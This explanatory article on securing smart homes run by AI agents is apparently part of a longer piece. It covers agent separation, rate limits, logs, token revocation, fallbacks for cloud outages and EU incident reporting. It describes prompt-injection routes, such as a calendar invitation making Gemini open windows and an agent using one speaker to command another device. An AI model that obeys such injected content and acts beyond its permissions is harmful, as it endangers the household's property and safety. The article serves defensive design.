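Agents can play spoken messages through the speakers on Google's platform. If Nora has a Google speaker and an Echo in the same kitchen, a manipulated agent could use the Google speaker to give the Echo commands. Google's ban on unlocking doors applies to the agent's commands to Google, not to what the Echo does after it hears a voice. The seemingly harmless permission to play a message might therefore give the agent access to everything the Echo controls. Requiring approval on Nora's phone to unlock the front door would block this route to it.

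### Separate agents and rate limits

Dividing the work among separate agents can keep a manipulated agent away from the other agents' devices, but only if no single program controls all the agents. In Gemini, one orchestrator controlled all the sub-agents, so a malicious calendar invitation could make Gemini open the windows.

Dividing Nora's devices between two agents by value alone would cut the worst loss from one agent by about half at best. The most even split gives one agent the garage, thermostat and lights ($5,051) and the other the car and oven ($5,000).

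Dividing the work by what each agent reads would be better. One agent could read Nora's messages and calendar but control only the lights and thermostat, which puts $51 at risk. Another could control the oven, garage and car, which puts $10,000 at risk, but read only what Nora types to it. A stranger's invitation then can't affect the second agent's devices, as long as the agents don't share a memory or tokens and no routine like Paul's window rule connects their devices.

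This arrangement is less convenient. The first agent can see that the family is eating at home, but Nora has to ask the second one to preheat the oven. The second agent can still misunderstand her, and a thief who gets its tokens can still cause $10,000 of losses.

Rate limits slow an attack, giving someone time to notice it. Suppose the thermostat maker lets each employee's account change settings in at most 20 homes an hour, and notices an intruder using one of those accounts after ten hours. The intruder reaches 200 homes instead of 7,000, and the loss falls from $350,000 to $10,000. Employees who need to fix thousands of thermostats after a bad update would have to get a colleague to lift the limit, which seems a reasonable inconvenience.

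A rate limit doesn't stop a burglar who needs to open one garage once. It was also the wrong remedy for DJI's fault, because Azdoufal's token should never have worked for anyone else's vacuum, however slowly he used it. But limiting how fast devices reconnect after an outage might have helped Wyze, whose software failed when too many came back at once, though some cameras would have stayed offline longer.

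### Limits built into devices

An oven can switch itself off after four hours, and a garage door can reverse when it touches something. Limits like these protect against a mistaken assistant, a thief with an access token and an intruder on the maker's server, as long as none of them can change the limits remotely.

The strictest limit is to leave a function out of the remote controls. Colombo could unlock the Teslas, but he had no access to the steering, accelerator or brakes. He still worried that someone could startle a driver on a motorway with sudden loud music, so the remaining functions also needed limits while the car was moving.

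A limit also has to allow for what happens after a device switches off. Ding and colleagues describe a heater in a baby's room, with a rule that turns it off above 82°F (28°C). The room could still reach 85°F (29°C) and stay there for about half an hour. The rule can also act late, because inexpensive sensors save battery by reporting infrequently. Two that the researchers examined report the temperature about every ten minutes to an hour. To keep the room below 82°F, the heater would have to switch off well before the room gets that warm.

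Ding and colleagues' system predicts temperature and other slow changes. It predicted risky situations with nearly 96% accuracy, but it needs to learn how each room behaves. A fixed limit inside a heater is much simpler and keeps working if the home platform fails.

Fixed limits are inflexible. If Nora wants to cook something for six hours, she has to walk to the oven and restart it. This is a small nuisance, but a heater that always stops after an hour would be a poor choice for someone who can't easily get out of bed.

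### Logs and lasting changes

A log can help someone notice an attack sooner and find out afterwards what the attack affected, though it doesn't stop anything by itself. Wyze knew which users had received other people's images and which users' images had gone to someone else, so it could tell each group what had happened. If Nora's platform records each command, the agent that sent it and the text the agent had just read, she can find out why the garage opened. The platform has to store the log where the assistant can't edit it.

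Somebody also has to see the important entries. Curry's friend could have objected immediately if Subaru had notified her of the new user on her account. Nora would want a similar message whenever somebody gains access to her house or car.

Logs reduce privacy, and they can increase the damage an intruder can do. Subaru kept a year of location records, one for each time a car's engine started or the car received a remote command. For Curry's mother, that was about 1,600 locations, accurate to within five metres. If Subaru had kept the records for only 30 days, the intruder would have got about a twelfth as many. Nora's log could keep the commands for a year but delete the family's movements after a week.

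An undo button is most useful after an attack if it covers settings as well as actions. Locking a car again does not remove a stranger who has been added as an authorised user. The platform should keep an earlier copy of the household's users, door codes, routines and linked apps, and show Nora what has changed since. She could then remove the stranger and any routines they had added.

Restoring the whole copy would be quicker, but it might delete the guest's new door code or bring back an app that Nora removed on purpose. Checking the changes one by one is safer, and most homes should have few to check.

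### Revoking tokens in a hurry

Revoking a token stops a thief who has copied it, but it is hard to know which tokens to revoke. After Colombo's report, Tesla revoked thousands, far more than he had confirmed as exposed.

Ending tokens early can be a nuisance for other owners. Electrek reported that apps such as TezLab stopped working for several owners when Tesla apparently ended many tokens early. The developer of another app thought Tesla was retiring an older type of token, so Colombo's report may not have been the only reason. Owners could fix the problem by reconnecting their accounts. Losing battery charts for a day is a minor inconvenience, but if Nora's heating depended on the token, she might come home to a cold house. Her thermostat should have its own schedule to fall back on.

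Once a token is revoked, every service that accepted it has to reject it. Colombo later found that he could still look up owners' email addresses with tokens Tesla had revoked, according to SecureWorld. Tesla fixed the flaw soon after he reported it.

Revoking a stolen token stops the thief from using it, but doesn't fix a server that accepts valid tokens for the wrong devices. DJI could have revoked Azdoufal's token, but other owners' tokens might have worked on his vacuum too. The company had to repair the way its servers checked which devices each token could access.

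### When the cloud is down

During the Wyze outage, users probably couldn't watch live video or view past events for several hours. Losing a camera is mostly an inconvenience, but a family that can't unlock its front door or turn on the heating has a more serious problem. Nora's house should have a mechanical key, a dial for the heating, ordinary light switches and a handle that disconnects the garage door from its motor.

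These controls also make it easier to contain an attack. If the heating works from the dial, Paul can unplug the router as soon as something looks wrong. This cuts off the cloud services that reach the house through it, no matter which tokens a thief has. Paul may hesitate too long if the house barely works without the internet.

Unplugging the router may stop the cameras recording just when the family needs them, and somebody has to be at home to do it. It also doesn't affect the car, which has its own mobile connection. Mechanical controls carry risks too, since somebody can lose or copy a key.

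Recovering from an outage can be as risky as the outage itself, as Wyze discovered. Suppose Nora's assistant asks to open the garage at 18:15, but the maker's server is down and the command waits until the server recovers at 21:00. The door would then open while the family is upstairs. Commands that open or heat something should expire within a minute or so. The platform should also check the state of each device before it restarts any routines, because people may have changed things by hand during the outage.

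### What manufacturers must report in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software products, now requires manufacturers to report some of these failures. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

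- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident

Manufacturers report through a single platform, which opened on the day the reporting duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Most reports go to the national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The Act's full technical rules for products don't apply until December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

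According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. If the DJI case happened today and the company again found only researchers' activity, it probably wouldn't have to report the flaw on that ground.

A severe incident can be an event that harms, or is capable of harming, a product's ability to protect sensitive data or important functions, even if no attacker is involved. A camera mix-up like Wyze's would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a flaw like DJI's would qualify if a well-meaning customer found it before anyone misused it.

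An assistant's mistakes fit these definitions poorly. If a stranger's invitation causes an assistant to open a garage, there is a malicious actor and a flaw, so the maker may well have to report it. But if the assistant opens the garage because it misunderstood "get the house ready", it may have followed every security rule, and the maker probably doesn't have to report anything, even if the family loses $5,000 in both cases.

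A warning within 24 hours would come too late to save Nora's bicycles, but it could still help other households, because the national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. The Act also lets anyone voluntarily report flaws, incidents and near misses, so Nora could report a garage door that opened for a stranger even if nobody took anything.
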